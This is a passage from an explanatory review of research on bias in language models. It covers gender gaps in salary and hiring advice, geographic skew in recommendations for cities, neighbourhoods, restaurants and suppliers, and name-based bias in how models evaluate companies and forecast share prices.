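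Keita and colleagues separated the two causes with another experiment on 300 résumés. They made four versions of each by combining a male or female name, title and pronouns with male-coded or female-coded wording. Suppose a model gives these salaries:

| | Female-coded wording | Male-coded wording |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's name | $80,000 | $81,500 |
| Man's name | $81,000 | $82,700 |

Changing only the name adds $1,000 in the first column and $1,200 in the second, an average of $1,100. Changing only the wording adds $1,500 in the first row and $1,700 in the second, an average of $1,600. The two averages add up to $2,700, the full gap between the original female and male versions. The name therefore accounts for 1,100 / 2,700, or about 41%, of the gap.

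The actual results covered only the White and Black versions. They included four models because GPT-3.5 was no longer available. In this table, "name" includes the title and pronouns, and "n.s." means the name's effect was not statistically significant.

| Role and model | Effect of male name | Effect of male-coded wording | Total gap | Name's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter, DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% | 59% |
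| Recruiter, Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% | 36% |
| Recruiter, Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% | 32% |
| Recruiter, GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (n.s.) | +1.03% | +0.62% | – |
| Senior expert, Llama | +1.99% | +1.68% | +3.67% | 54% |
| Senior expert, Mistral | +0.47% (n.s.) | +2.85% | +3.32% | – |
| Senior expert, DeepSeek | +0.45% (n.s.) | +1.51% | +1.96% | – |
| Senior expert, GPT-4o-mini | −0.19% (n.s.) | +1.49% | +1.29% | – |

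Male-coded wording raised the salary in all eight cases, but a male name did so in only four and had little effect in the others. In those four, the name accounted for about a third to three-fifths of the gap. Averaged over all eight, the name added about 0.8% and the total gap was about 2.6%, so the name's share was about 30%.

Deleting names would therefore leave much of this gap in place. Whether the remaining gap counts as bias depends on what the wording shows about the applicant. A higher salary for a board committee chair than for a team lead may be reasonable, but a higher salary for an applicant who writes "decisive" rather than "empathetic" is harder to defend. A model that raises its salary estimate equally for every résumé containing "decisive" could still disadvantage women if they use the word less often.

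The wording of a job advert can also affect how models score candidates. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), models acting as recruiters scored women 0.82 points lower when the advert used assertive rather than cooperative language. Men's scores fell by 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant.

### Job lists and written recommendations

On average, the job lists for the male and female versions of a résumé shared only about one to two and a half of their top five titles. But a model can also give different lists for the same prompt, so Keita and colleagues checked how often this happened.

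The overlap between two lists is the number of job titles they share divided by the number of different titles across both. Two lists of five with three titles in common have seven different titles between them, so their overlap is 3/7, or about 0.43. In a small test of GPT-4o-mini with eight résumés, the overlap was 0.517 when the prompt stayed the same and 0.527 when the gender changed. At least for this model, most of the variation in the lists seems to be random.

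The first job suggested was managerial slightly more often for men, by 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points, and the difference was significant in eight of the ten combinations of model and role. The leadership roles in the male versions could explain this, but the experiment on wording did not test that explanation because it did not include job lists.

The written recommendations also differed by gender. Adjectives describing warm qualities, such as friendliness or kindness, made up a larger share for women than for men, by 0.84 to 2.28 percentage points. Adjectives describing agency, such as assertiveness, made up a larger share for men, by 0.33 to 2.09 points. These differences appeared in every model and role.

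However, most of this language probably came from the résumés themselves. When Keita and colleagues kept the wording fixed and changed only the name, title and pronouns, just one of 16 tests of warmth and agency was significant, with GPT-4o-mini using a smaller share of agency words for men. Still, some difference in warmth remained for DeepSeek, GPT-3.5 and Llama after the researchers removed the words they had added to only one gender's résumés.

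Another experiment supports the idea that models were mainly repeating the descriptions. Leininger and colleagues found no broad gender difference in assertive or cooperative language in the German résumés that models wrote, despite the subtler differences in word choice.

### Why rare differences in summaries can matter

A name can change individual decisions even when its effects cancel out on average, as happened with GPT-oss-120b's interview decisions. This can happen even if the name makes no difference to most applicants, as long as it sharply raises a few scores and sharply lowers a few others.

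Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, looked for such cases in nearly one million résumé summaries. They created 1,073 résumés from standard descriptions of work tasks and matched them with real job adverts. Four models summarised each résumé under names associated with eight combinations of race and gender. Every summary had three factual sentences and a fourth explaining how the applicant's experience fitted the job.

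The average length and tone of the summaries barely changed with the name. Large differences were rare and occurred mainly in the fourth sentence, especially with the three open-weight models. For one chief executive application, Llama described "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name, but listed staff management and "fiscal accountability" as experience under a Black man's name. A program that measures agency in text scored the two sentences 0.08 and 0.90 out of 1, respectively.

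To see whether such differences could affect hiring, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini and Gemma score applicants from 1 to 10. Each model saw the résumé, the fourth sentence alone or the full summary. These are the results for summaries written by Gemma:

| Model scoring the applicant | Text it received | Scores differed by at least 2 points across the eight names | Pairs of names with different decisions at a cut-off of 6 |
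|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Fourth sentence | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Full summary | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Fourth sentence | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Full summary | 8.3% | 4.4% |

Decisions based on the fourth sentence alone were the least stable. Full summaries were not clearly worse than résumés overall, and with GPT-4o-mini they changed slightly fewer decisions. But in the 10% of cases where the fourth sentence varied most in agency, 15.2% of full summaries produced a difference of at least two points, compared with 7.2% of résumés.

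An ordinary audit could miss this problem. Some groups did significantly better than others when the models scored résumés directly, but those differences disappeared when GPT-4o-mini saw only the fourth sentence, even though individual decisions became less consistent. This is unfair to an applicant whose result changes with the name, although it isn't demographic bias in the usual sense because no group consistently loses.

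Nghiem and colleagues also ran each application twice under the same name. Of the cases with unusually large differences between names, 72% to 88% also showed unusually large changes when the name stayed the same, so much of the variation was not specific to names. An employer could therefore find most of these cases by running each application twice, without knowing anyone's race or gender, and pass them to a person. The experiment used models to make the hiring decisions, so it doesn't show whether human recruiters would react to the same differences.

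### Salary advice from newer models

Newer models also suggest higher salaries for men. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 80,000 requests for negotiation advice. The candidates had the same qualifications and differed only in their first names and pronouns. All the names were typical of White Americans.

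All four models recommended a higher target salary for men, by amounts ranging from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude. The average gap was $5,820, but Claude accounted for about two-thirds of it, so the average is a poor estimate of the gap a user of another model would see.

The models also ranked 25 items a candidate could negotiate. They gave remote work, parental leave and flexible hours higher priority for women, and stock options, relocation assistance and severance pay higher priority for men. In ratings by 500 American adults, the items ranked higher for women tended to be associated with caregivers, and those ranked higher for men with breadwinners.

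Born and colleagues consider the possibility that women value flexibility more on average and that the models were reflecting this. They argue that the advice would still be discriminatory, because the requests included nothing about the candidate's family or priorities. Such advice is also hard to question, because a suggestion to negotiate parental leave is sensible by itself, and a woman who receives it cannot see that a man with the same background would have got different advice.

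### Why women can get more offers but lower salaries

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* provides the clearest evidence that hiring decisions can favour one gender while salaries favour another. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo took 120 résumés from the collection that Keita and colleagues later used, and changed only the name or pronouns. In separate questions, they asked seven models to rate how qualified each candidate was, decide whether to hire them and choose a salary to offer.

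The models generally rated women as more qualified and were about 14% more likely to hire them, but all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women lower pay. The pay gap across all industries was under three cents on the dollar. The paper appeared in April 2026 but draws on a 2024 thesis. Its models, which include Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0, are even older than most of those in the salary experiment by Keita and colleagues.

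Newer models show a similar pattern when one compares different experiments:

| Model | Hiring decision or score | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Advanced women 0.84 points more often (Gao and colleagues) | 1.3% to 2.0% higher with a man's name (Keita and colleagues) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No significant gap (Gao and colleagues) | Higher for men (Born and colleagues) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Higher scores for women (Hoffstedde and colleagues) | $15,915 higher for men (Born and colleagues) |
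| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Higher scores for women (Hoffstedde and colleagues) | Higher for men (Born and colleagues) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No significant gap (Hoffstedde and colleagues) | $1,594 higher for men (Born and colleagues) |

These comparisons are less reliable than asking one model both questions about the same candidate, because the studies differ in other ways. For example, Hoffstedde and colleagues used Japanese résumés, while Born and colleagues asked for advice about American jobs.

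Gerszberg and colleagues found that the same models, given the same résumés, rated women higher than men but offered them lower salaries. Differences between models or résumés therefore cannot fully explain the conflict. The lower offers are also unlikely to reflect a lower assessment of women's qualifications, given the higher ratings. Nor do they reflect doubt about hiring women, because in the separate salary question, the employer had already found a candidate it was excited to hire.

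Gender-coded wording explains only some of the results. In GPT-4o-mini, a man's name did not significantly raise the estimated salary when the wording was the same, so its salary estimates do not conflict with the preference for women that Gao and colleagues found in its interview decisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, a man's name still raised the estimated salary, so the conflict remains.

Models may also treat a salary question as a request to predict what someone earns. Keita and colleagues told the models to "predict the candidate's annual salary", and a model could give a lower figure for a woman because women earn less on average. This can't fully explain the results of the other experiments, in which models chose an offer or advised a candidate what to request, although a model might still base an offer or advice on existing pay differences.

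Post-training may also have done more to discourage bias against women in hiring decisions than in salaries, while pretraining text still portrays men and women differently. These experiments can't test this because none compared a model before and after post-training. Researchers could more easily test whether the type of question matters in current models by asking one model whether to hire a candidate, what the candidate probably earns now and what salary to offer, changing only the name. If a gender gap appeared in the predicted salary but not in the offer, the model would be describing existing pay differences without recommending them.

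## Tests of advice about cities, neighbourhoods and suppliers

People also ask language models questions whose answers depend more on the place than on the person, such as what a nurse earns in a given city, which town would suit a new bakery or which accounting software to buy. Good answers to these questions often differ from place to place, so researchers need something outside the model to compare its answers with.

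### Two ways to measure geographic bias

When a question has a correct answer, researchers can measure the model's error and check whether it is larger for some places than for others. If nurses in a city earn $80,000 and the model estimates $88,000, the error is 10%. If the model is off by 20% in a smaller city, it is less useful to people there, whether its estimate is too high or too low.

A question about where to open a bakery has no single correct answer, so researchers compare how often a model recommends each place with a benchmark. The choice of benchmark can change the result. Suppose a state has 100 towns, and the largest has 40% of the population and gets 60% of the recommendations. That is 60 times what it would get if every town were recommended equally often, but 1.5 times its share of the population. Neither benchmark measures how well a bakery would do in each town.

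### Errors in large and small places

Early work found that models' answers about geography were often accurate but also reflected stereotypes. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) gave models the coordinates, address and surroundings of places around the world and asked them to rate each place on various measures from 0.0 to 9.9. They compared the ratings with real data using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the model puts every place in the right order and 0 when its order is unrelated to the true one. The best correlations were 0.84 for population density, 0.85 for infant mortality and 0.89 for average temperature.

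The researchers also asked about attractiveness, intelligence and morality. Ratings tended to be higher for places with higher infant survival rates, a stand-in for better living conditions, with correlations of up to 0.70. The researchers argued that an unbiased model would give every place the same rating, rate places at random or refuse to answer.

A rank correlation ignores the size of the differences, so a model that rated rich places 5.1 and poor ones 5.0 could look extremely biased. Manvi and colleagues therefore multiplied the correlation, ρ, by the average distance of the ratings from their mean (MAD) and by the square of the share of questions the model answered, *a*:

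bias score = ρ × MAD × *a*²

If the correlation is 0.7 and the average distance is 1 point, a model that always answers scores 0.7, while one that answers half the time scores 0.175. By this measure, GPT-4 Turbo was much less biased than Gemini Pro.

Campanella and van der Goot (2024), in *Big City Bias*, tested questions closer to those a job seeker would ask. They had five models estimate salaries, employers' local headcounts and driving times in 384 US metropolitan areas. The table compares average errors in the ten largest and ten smallest areas.

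| Task | GPT-4's error, largest areas | GPT-4's error, smallest areas | Increase for GPT-4 | Increase across the five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 13% | 23% | 77% | 8% to 77% |
| Local employees | 69% | 244% | 256% | 37% to 907% |
| Driving time | 57% | 233% | 312% | 73% to 312% |

Campanella and van der Goot summarise the gap as "upwards of 300%", but only two of the 15 comparisons exceed that. One Llama 2 model has identical results for employers and driving times, probably because of a copying error. Salary estimates, which matter most for hiring, had the smallest gap.

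Percentage errors may also exaggerate the difference for employers, because small cities tend to have smaller employers. Guessing 200 employees when the true number is 50 is an error of 300%, while guessing 5,150 instead of 5,000 is an error of 3%, although both guesses are off by 150. The study didn't record whether models guessed too high or too low, so it can't show whether they would advise people in small cities to ask for too little.

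*Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?* (Gao and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) tested models on over 12,000 questions based on census data, local news and social media, and found that they were especially weak on numerical questions. The University of Oxford's *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 20 million ChatGPT queries, in which the answers favoured wealthier, Western regions. Favouring a rich country isn't always a mistake, because some of the questions, such as which country is safer, are at least partly factual, but it is harder to defend when the question is where people are more beautiful.

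### Which cities and towns models recommend

In *Unequal Opportunities* (2025), Dudy, Tholeti and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, to recommend US cities and towns to move to, visit or start a business in. They based the questions, listed in *Supplementary material for Unequal Opportunities* (2025), on Reddit posts. One person wanted to open a coffee bookstore in Oregon, and another was moving to New Jersey.

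The researchers measured how strongly the recommendations clustered on a few places, for example by calculating the share going to the five most common ones. They also compared the recommended places on census measures such as race, income, rent, poverty and disability, and found consistent demographic biases. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, describe the result as a skew towards affluent areas.

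Favouring affluent towns may be reasonable for some of these questions. A bookstore needs customers with money to spend, and a tourist needs hotels. The case is weaker for someone moving house, who would probably pay higher rent in an affluent town. A fair benchmark would therefore differ for the three purposes.

### Recommending neighbourhoods to buyers and renters

Advice about where to live can reinforce segregation if it depends on the user's race. US law prohibits steering people towards or away from neighbourhoods because of a protected characteristic. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models for steering in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York. The models recommended five zip codes to a home buyer who was described as Black, Hispanic or White, or whose race was not given.

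In every city, at least one model tended to send Black buyers to zip codes with more Black residents and White buyers to zip codes with more White residents. More models usually steered buyers when the prompt included a preference, such as a budget or a walkable area. Results for Hispanic buyers varied most, and some models recommended zip codes with fewer Hispanic residents. Finding no steering in one city is therefore only weak evidence that a model won't steer buyers in another.

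A later experiment that gave models a fixed list of homes found almost no steering. For *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, Lo (2026) wrote 150 descriptions of renters in New York and matched each with 120 real listings. Three newer models, including Claude Opus 5, chose from the listings, and Lo varied identity cues such as the renter's name or use of a housing voucher. Of 48 planned comparisons between identities, 47 showed no significant difference, and the other slightly favoured voucher holders.

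The results may differ because a fixed list leaves less room for assumptions about where someone belongs. But Lo's models were also newer, and a name is a subtler cue than a stated race. Running both tasks on the same models with the same cues would show which difference matters.

Although treatment was equal, the advice was often poor. For 39% of the recommendations in Lo's study, the list also contained a home that was cheaper and closer to work than the recommended one, with at least as many bedrooms. This share depends on how many suitable homes the list contains, and it ranged from about 18% to 51% when Lo changed the lists.

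### Restaurants that models invent or overlook

Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, asked five models for restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods of Boston, Chicago, Houston, New York and San Francisco. They used 320 user profiles that varied in age, income, sex and whether the person was a local or a visitor. Each answer named ten restaurants. They ran the experiment once without giving the models a list of venues and once with a list of 100 real ones to choose from, making nearly a million requests in total.

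Without a list, 31.1% of the names the models gave did not match a real venue. This figure counts each name once per neighbourhood, even if a model repeated it, so the share in a typical answer could differ. Some of the unmatched names may belong to restaurants that had closed. Lo cites Pitenin's audit of cafés and restaurants in Bali, which found that outdated information was a bigger problem than invention. When Chen and colleagues rechecked the names against 2026 listings, the same neighbourhoods had the worst results, but this doesn't show how far the 31.1% average would fall.

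The models never mentioned 94.2% of real venues. The limit of ten venues per answer helps explain this, since a dense area can have thousands of places to eat within the 5-kilometre search radius.

The experiment with a fixed list is a better test. A model that picked ten of the 100 venues at random for each profile would almost certainly choose every venue at least once, but the models never chose 41.5% of them. All five models left out the same 18.8% of venues, compared with 2.0% if their choices had been independent, so a restaurant that one model leaves out may well be left out by the others too. It is unclear from the main description of the method whether the order of the list changed, so a shared preference for venues near the top could explain some of the agreement.

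Leaving out most of the list isn't necessarily a failure, because a model that always chose the ten best restaurants would leave out the other 90. But the models didn't seem to choose mainly on quality. A venue's number of Yelp reviews was a far better predictor of whether it appeared than its average rating was.

Chen and colleagues conclude that models overlook places even when they have the information. This goes too far, because the list contained only names and addresses. The models had to rely on what they had learned about each place in training, so gaps in the training data could explain why they favoured places with more reviews. Adding menus, prices and ratings to the list would test this.

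Newer models reduced both problems but did not eliminate them. The share of unmatched names fell from 35.2% for GPT-4o-mini to 24.3% for GPT-6 Luna, and the share of real venues never mentioned fell from 97.7% to 91.1%. Giving GPT-6 Luna access to web search significantly reduced unmatched names in only two of the five cities. In three cities, the model omitted more real venues with search than without it.

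The user's profile also changed the advice. Choosing from the same list, models sent people earning over $200,000 to places where customers spent more than twice as much as at those recommended to people earning under $25,000. Some of this difference is helpful, since richer people can afford more. But when every user stated the same generous budget, models still sent the highest earners to places that cost about $13 more per transaction.

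### How much business could move

Chen and colleagues also estimated what would happen if 10% of restaurant visits followed the models' recommendations. For each restaurant, they calculated:

change in visits = 10% × (share of recommendations − current share of visits) × total visits in the neighbourhood

Suppose restaurants in a neighbourhood get a million visits a year, and a burger restaurant gets 2% of the visits but 0.5% of the recommendations. If 10% of visits followed the recommendations, the burger restaurant would lose 10% × (2% − 0.5%) × 1,000,000 = 1,500 visits a year, or $18,000 at $12 per visit.

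In the simulation, each McDonald's lost about $42,000 a year on average, while each independent restaurant gained about $14,000. Fast-food outlets lost about $13,500 each, and seafood restaurants gained about $23,800.

These amounts are only illustrative because nobody observed diners following the advice. The simulation assumes that someone who switches from a burger restaurant to a seafood restaurant will spend whatever customers usually spend there, but many people would stick to their budget or eat out less often. It also counts all 320 profiles equally, although tourists and people earning over $200,000 may make up a much smaller share of actual diners than of the profiles. The move from chains to independent restaurants is more believable than the dollar amounts.

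### Whether models favour global suppliers

Restaurants compete mostly with their neighbours, but a software company in Estonia competes with American ones. *Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim, 2024), an early study, suggested that models would favour global companies over local ones. In the study, four models completed sentences about shoes, clothes, drinks and electronics with a positive, neutral or negative word. The models tended to choose more positive words for global brands than for local ones, although the correlations were weak, at 0.06 to 0.19.

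The preference changed when the user stated their country and said that a global and a local brand cost the same. Three of the models then chose the local brand 75% to 85% of the time, while Gemma chose the global one 77% of the time. GPT-4o chose local brands for almost everything except electronics. The models chose between the phrases "a global brand" and "a local brand", so these results don't show whether a model would name a local company without prompting.

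In *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, Żatuchin (2026) asked ChatGPT to name actual products. He used the logged-out website in August 2026 through internet connections in four countries, and varied the language of the question separately from the country. For a question about accounting software for freelancers, the table shows how many times out of six identical requests ChatGPT named the most common local and global products.

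| Connection | Language of the question | Top local product | Top global product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | German | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Berlin | English | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Oslo | Norwegian | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Oslo | English | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Istanbul | Turkish | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Istanbul | English | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Tallinn | Estonian | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Tallinn | Russian | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
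| Tallinn | English | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

ChatGPT was much less likely to name local products when asked in English, even over the same connection. In two of the English answers in Tallinn, it gave Estonian tax rules as a reason to choose a local product but listed only foreign ones. It could name Estonian products, since it did so when asked in Estonian or Russian.

The connection's location affected which country's products ChatGPT treated as local. When Żatuchin asked in Turkish from Berlin, it replied in Turkish but named German products in most answers and Turkish ones only rarely. For questions asked in Russian from Tallinn, it named Estonian suppliers and no Russian ones, but the study had no connection from Russia for comparison.

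Language made no difference when the question was about project-management software. ChatGPT recommended global products such as Asana and ClickUp in every country and never named a local one, although Germany, for example, has several. Żatuchin suggests that national regulation explains the contrast with accounting software, which has to follow local tax rules. Two types of software are too few to establish this. Alternatively, ChatGPT may have searched for web pages in the language of the question and found more local accounting products that way.

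The samples are also small, so a product named in six out of six answers could have a true rate as low as about 61%. Still, the differences in Istanbul and Tallinn are too large for chance to be a good explanation. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how visible brands are in AI answers, and so has a commercial interest in showing that language matters.

The earlier finding that models favour global brands held in every language for project-management software. For accounting software, it held in English but reversed when the buyer used the country's main language. Models may therefore readily suggest an Estonian accounting company to people who ask in Estonian, but not to residents of Estonia who ask in English.

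A buyer's location is relevant when recommending tax software, but models also use location when it is irrelevant. Col and Chan added a country to the user's profile and then made requests unrelated to geography. Llama 3.1-8B mentioned the country in up to 31.7% of its answers, compared with 0.04% without the profile. When a user whose profile listed Kiribati asked for a metaphor about time, Qwen3-8B described time as "a tide in Kiribati".

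### Whether recommendations make rich places richer

Dudy and colleagues warn that biased recommendations could widen economic gaps by sending more people and businesses to places that are already rich. This would happen only if models favoured rich places more than search engines, guidebooks and friends already do, people followed the advice, and the places benefited from the extra visitors, residents or firms.

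Several audits show that models favour rich places or give better advice about them. In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues analysed over 25,000 university recommendations from three models and found that they strongly favoured institutions in the Global North. *Richer Output for Richer Countries* (2025) found that travel advice for poorer countries was less distinctive and mentioned fewer specific places. A traveller might therefore find it less useful, even if the model did not recommend a richer country instead.

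The restaurant results fit this pattern less well. Chen and colleagues found no significant link between a neighbourhood's income and the share of its restaurants that models overlooked, with or without a list. Richer neighbourhoods also had more unmatched names than otherwise similar poorer ones. These comparisons adjusted for reviews, visits and education, which often go together with income, so the adjustment could hide some of the advantage of richer neighbourhoods. There is stronger evidence that models favour places that are already popular, since more visits and more reviews each made a restaurant more likely to appear.

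Little of this research measures what users do. Lo cites a test at a Latin American housing marketplace in which reordering search results with a language model increased scheduled viewings by 4.8%. This suggests that rankings can affect behaviour, but it doesn't show that people chose richer neighbourhoods or that anyone moved.

A randomised experiment could provide better evidence. Researchers could recruit people who were planning to move or travel, give some of them a model's recommendations and let the others search as usual, then record where everyone went and how much they spent. If the people given recommendations chose richer places more often than the others did, that would support the first part of the claim. Finding out whether those places became richer as a result would take longer and require data on local incomes, rents and business revenue, both there and in the places people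 no longer chose.

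## Tests of how models evaluate companies and founders

Investors, lenders and buyers also ask models questions about particular companies, such as how risky one looks or what its shares will be worth in six months. The company's name can affect the answer even when the prompt contains all the relevant facts, and some prompts contain little except the name.

Two 2026 studies of how models evaluate companies appear to contradict each other. In one, models rated companies from the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) slightly lower than Western companies. In the other, ChatGPT was too optimistic about Chinese companies. There is much less research on founders and their business proposals.

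### How an entity swap measures bias

In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) tested models on politicians, countries and 1,200 companies using entity swaps, which change only the name in a text. To balance the list of companies, they had GPT-5.1 name 20 for each combination of six regions and ten industries. They checked 200 of the companies by hand and found no errors.

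GPT-5.1 also wrote about 4,100 sentences with a placeholder for the company's name. One describes customer reviews that mention recurring defects in several products. Sixteen open-weight models then labelled the sentences in English, Chinese and Russian. The four tasks were to judge financial risk, product quality, the seriousness of a regulatory violation, and whether the sentence was positive or negative about the company. Each sentence was supposed to contain enough evidence for the right label, so the name should have made no difference.

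The researchers used the probability that a model gave to each label, which reveals smaller effects than the final answer does. For financial risk, the raw score is:

raw score = 4 × P(no risk) + 3 × P(low) + 2 × P(moderate) + 1 × P(high)

Suppose a model rates the risk described in a sentence that mentions delays and irregularities. When the sentence names a Danish company, the model assigns probabilities of 20% to low risk, 60% to moderate and 20% to high, for a raw score of 2.0. When it names a Kenyan company, the probabilities are 10%, 60% and 30%, and the score is 1.8. The most probable label is "moderate" in both cases, so a test that recorded only the label would not show the difference.

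The next step compares each score with those of all the other companies in the same sentence:

standardised score = (raw score − average for that sentence) / standard deviation for that sentence

If the average is 1.9 and the standard deviation is 0.2, the Danish company gets +0.5 and the Kenyan one −0.5. A company's bias score is the average of these numbers over all the sentences in each task, then over the four tasks.

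Standardised scores can be combined across tasks with different numbers of labels, but they don't show the absolute size of the effect. For example, two raw scores of 1.901 and 1.899, with a standard deviation of 0.002, would become +0.5 and −0.5.

### How large the gap is in practice

Western companies had an average bias score of 0.045 and Global South companies −0.023, a gap of 0.068. Elbouanani and colleagues report an effect size of 0.596, which is the gap divided by the typical variation in companies' average scores, and they class it as medium. If those averages follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Western company would have a higher average score than a randomly chosen Global South company about 66% of the time.

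For a single sentence, the Western company would score higher only about 52% of the time. The effect looks larger in the averages because averaging thousands of sentences removes most of the random variation. An analyst who asked a model about one news item would probably not notice the bias, but a fund that ranked companies on thousands of news items might end up with fewer companies from the Global South.

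The overall gap may also hide larger gaps on individual measures that partly cancel out. The models associated European companies with high quality but also with more regulatory violations. They rated African companies lower on quality and sentiment but associated them with fewer violations. The bias could therefore run in opposite directions for a lender checking for legal trouble and a buyer checking quality.

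Some of the gap may come from how well known the companies are. Google had the highest score (0.82), followed by Microsoft, and Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, had the lowest (−0.59). Companies from North America and Europe also scored higher than those from Oceania, where most large companies are from Australia or New Zealand. National wealth doesn't explain that difference well, but global fame might. The researchers balanced the list by region and industry, but not by how much text exists about each company.

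Replacing the company names with "X" did not significantly change the models' accuracy, so an investor who wants a judgement based only on the text could remove the names and lose little accuracy. This weakens the argument that using a company's reputation is reasonable when a sentence is ambiguous. Some sentences may have been unclear, since the models often disagreed with the intended labels, especially for regulatory violations, where the average F1 score was only 0.375.

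The results were also fairly similar on real text. For companies, bias scores from the invented sentences correlated at 0.73 to 0.95 with scores from 383 samples of financial text. GPT-5.1 had rewritten the real samples where necessary to remove other clues, which could have made them more like the invented ones. The study did not test full company reports, where one name might matter less among many other facts.

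### Effects of model size, tuning and language

Larger models' bias scores were further from zero than those of smaller models, by an average of 0.105 compared with 0.076. These averages cover politicians and countries as well as companies. Because the scores are standardised, a larger deviation may mean that a model reacts to a name more consistently across sentences, rather than more strongly in each one.

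Instruction tuning seemed to reduce bias without changing its direction. The average deviation was 0.432 for untuned models and 0.346 for tuned ones. However, the paper gives the same two numbers for a different measure, the variation between languages, so at least one pair is probably a mistake. Separate comparisons of the tuned and untuned versions of two Qwen3 models do support the finding that tuning reduces bias.

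The deviations were more than twice as large in English (0.203) as in Chinese (0.085) or Russian (0.088), but the preference for Western companies and countries persisted in all three languages. Language therefore had less effect here than when ChatGPT recommended accounting software.

Elbouanani and colleagues also write that Chinese and Russian entities scored lower in their own languages than in English. The averages for Russian entities fit this (−0.031 in Russian and 0.001 in English), but those for Chinese entities, as printed, show the reverse (0.021 in Chinese and −0.054 in English).

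### Forecasts for Chinese companies

*When LLMs Go Abroad* (Cao, Wang and Yi, 2026) gave models almost no evidence about each company, unlike an entity swap, in which the model reads some. The researchers gave ChatGPT 4.1 and DeepSeek R1 the names and ticker symbols of 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai or Shenzhen. Acting as professional financial analysts, the models had to predict each company's share price and earnings per share on December 31, 2024, without looking anything up. They also wrote a short description of each business, and the researchers measured its tone by counting positive and negative financial words.

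Both models' training data ended around the middle of 2024, so the forecasts covered about six months that were not in the data. When the researchers repeated the requests a week later, the new forecasts correlated with the old ones at more than 0.95.

ChatGPT was more optimistic on all three tasks. Its price forecasts averaged 2.42 renminbi (RMB) higher, or 12.5% of the average actual price of 19.28 RMB. Its earnings forecasts were higher by 0.40 RMB per share, or 68% of average actual earnings, and its descriptions were more positive. Cao and colleagues call this foreign bias, meaning a model systematically misjudges foreign companies compared with a model trained where those companies get better coverage.

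The reported averages imply that DeepSeek's average forecast was about 19.6 RMB and ChatGPT's about 22.0 RMB. DeepSeek's was close to the actual average price, but its predictions for individual companies were poor. Zhang (2026), in *When LLMs Go Abroad*, a discussion with the same title as the paper, calculates that DeepSeek's typical error was 8.83 RMB, more than 40% of the average forecast. ChatGPT's errors were 12.3% larger.

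Zhang also points out that all the forecasts came from one date and that the study did not compare the two models with other American or Chinese ones. If Chinese shares had risen more in late 2024, ChatGPT's higher forecasts might have been more accurate. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that the models differ than it does about which one is wrong.

Earnings depend less on market sentiment, and both models overestimated them on average. The averages imply forecasts of about 0.77 RMB per share for DeepSeek and 1.17 for ChatGPT, when actual earnings averaged about 0.59. The paper also reports that ChatGPT's errors on earnings were 67.8% larger, a difference of 1.81. A difference that large is hard to believe if the unit is RMB per share, since 80% of all the forecasts were between 0.15 and 1.85. The researchers may have scaled the errors in a way they did not describe.

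### Tests of what caused the optimism

Cao and colleagues suspected that ChatGPT had been trained on less news about Chinese companies. They could not inspect either model's training text, so they used news databases as a stand-in. Over two years, the average company appeared in 26.9 articles in Chinese outlets and 1.7 in American ones. The Chinese articles were more negative on balance, while the American ones were slightly positive.

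For each company, they calculated a coverage gap:

coverage gap = (Chinese articles − US articles) / (Chinese articles + US articles)

A company with nine negative articles in Chinese outlets and one in American outlets has a negative-news gap of (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. ChatGPT's price forecasts were about 0.3 RMB higher than DeepSeek's when negative coverage was equal in the two countries (a gap of 0) and about 3 RMB higher when all of it was in Chinese outlets (a gap of 1).

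The researchers then changed the companies, the information or the prompt. In this table, a positive number means ChatGPT was more optimistic than DeepSeek, and "n.s." means the difference was not statistically significant. Figures are in RMB, except for US companies.

| Test | Gap in price forecasts | Gap in earnings forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies, main test | +2.42 | +0.40 |
| Chinese companies also listed in the US | +1.68 | +0.18 |
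| Chinese news added to the prompt | −0.80 (n.s.) | +0.02 (n.s.) |
| Invented companies with Chinese names | −0.23 (n.s.) | +0.08 (n.s.) |
| US companies | −0.15 (n.s.) | −0.10 (n.s.) |
| Prompt in Mandarin | +1.52 | +0.25 |
| Online search switched on | +0.53 | +0.10 |
| ChatGPT-5 nano instead of ChatGPT 4.1 | +1.66 | +0.18 |
| Forecast for twelve months ahead | +1.85 | +0.32 |

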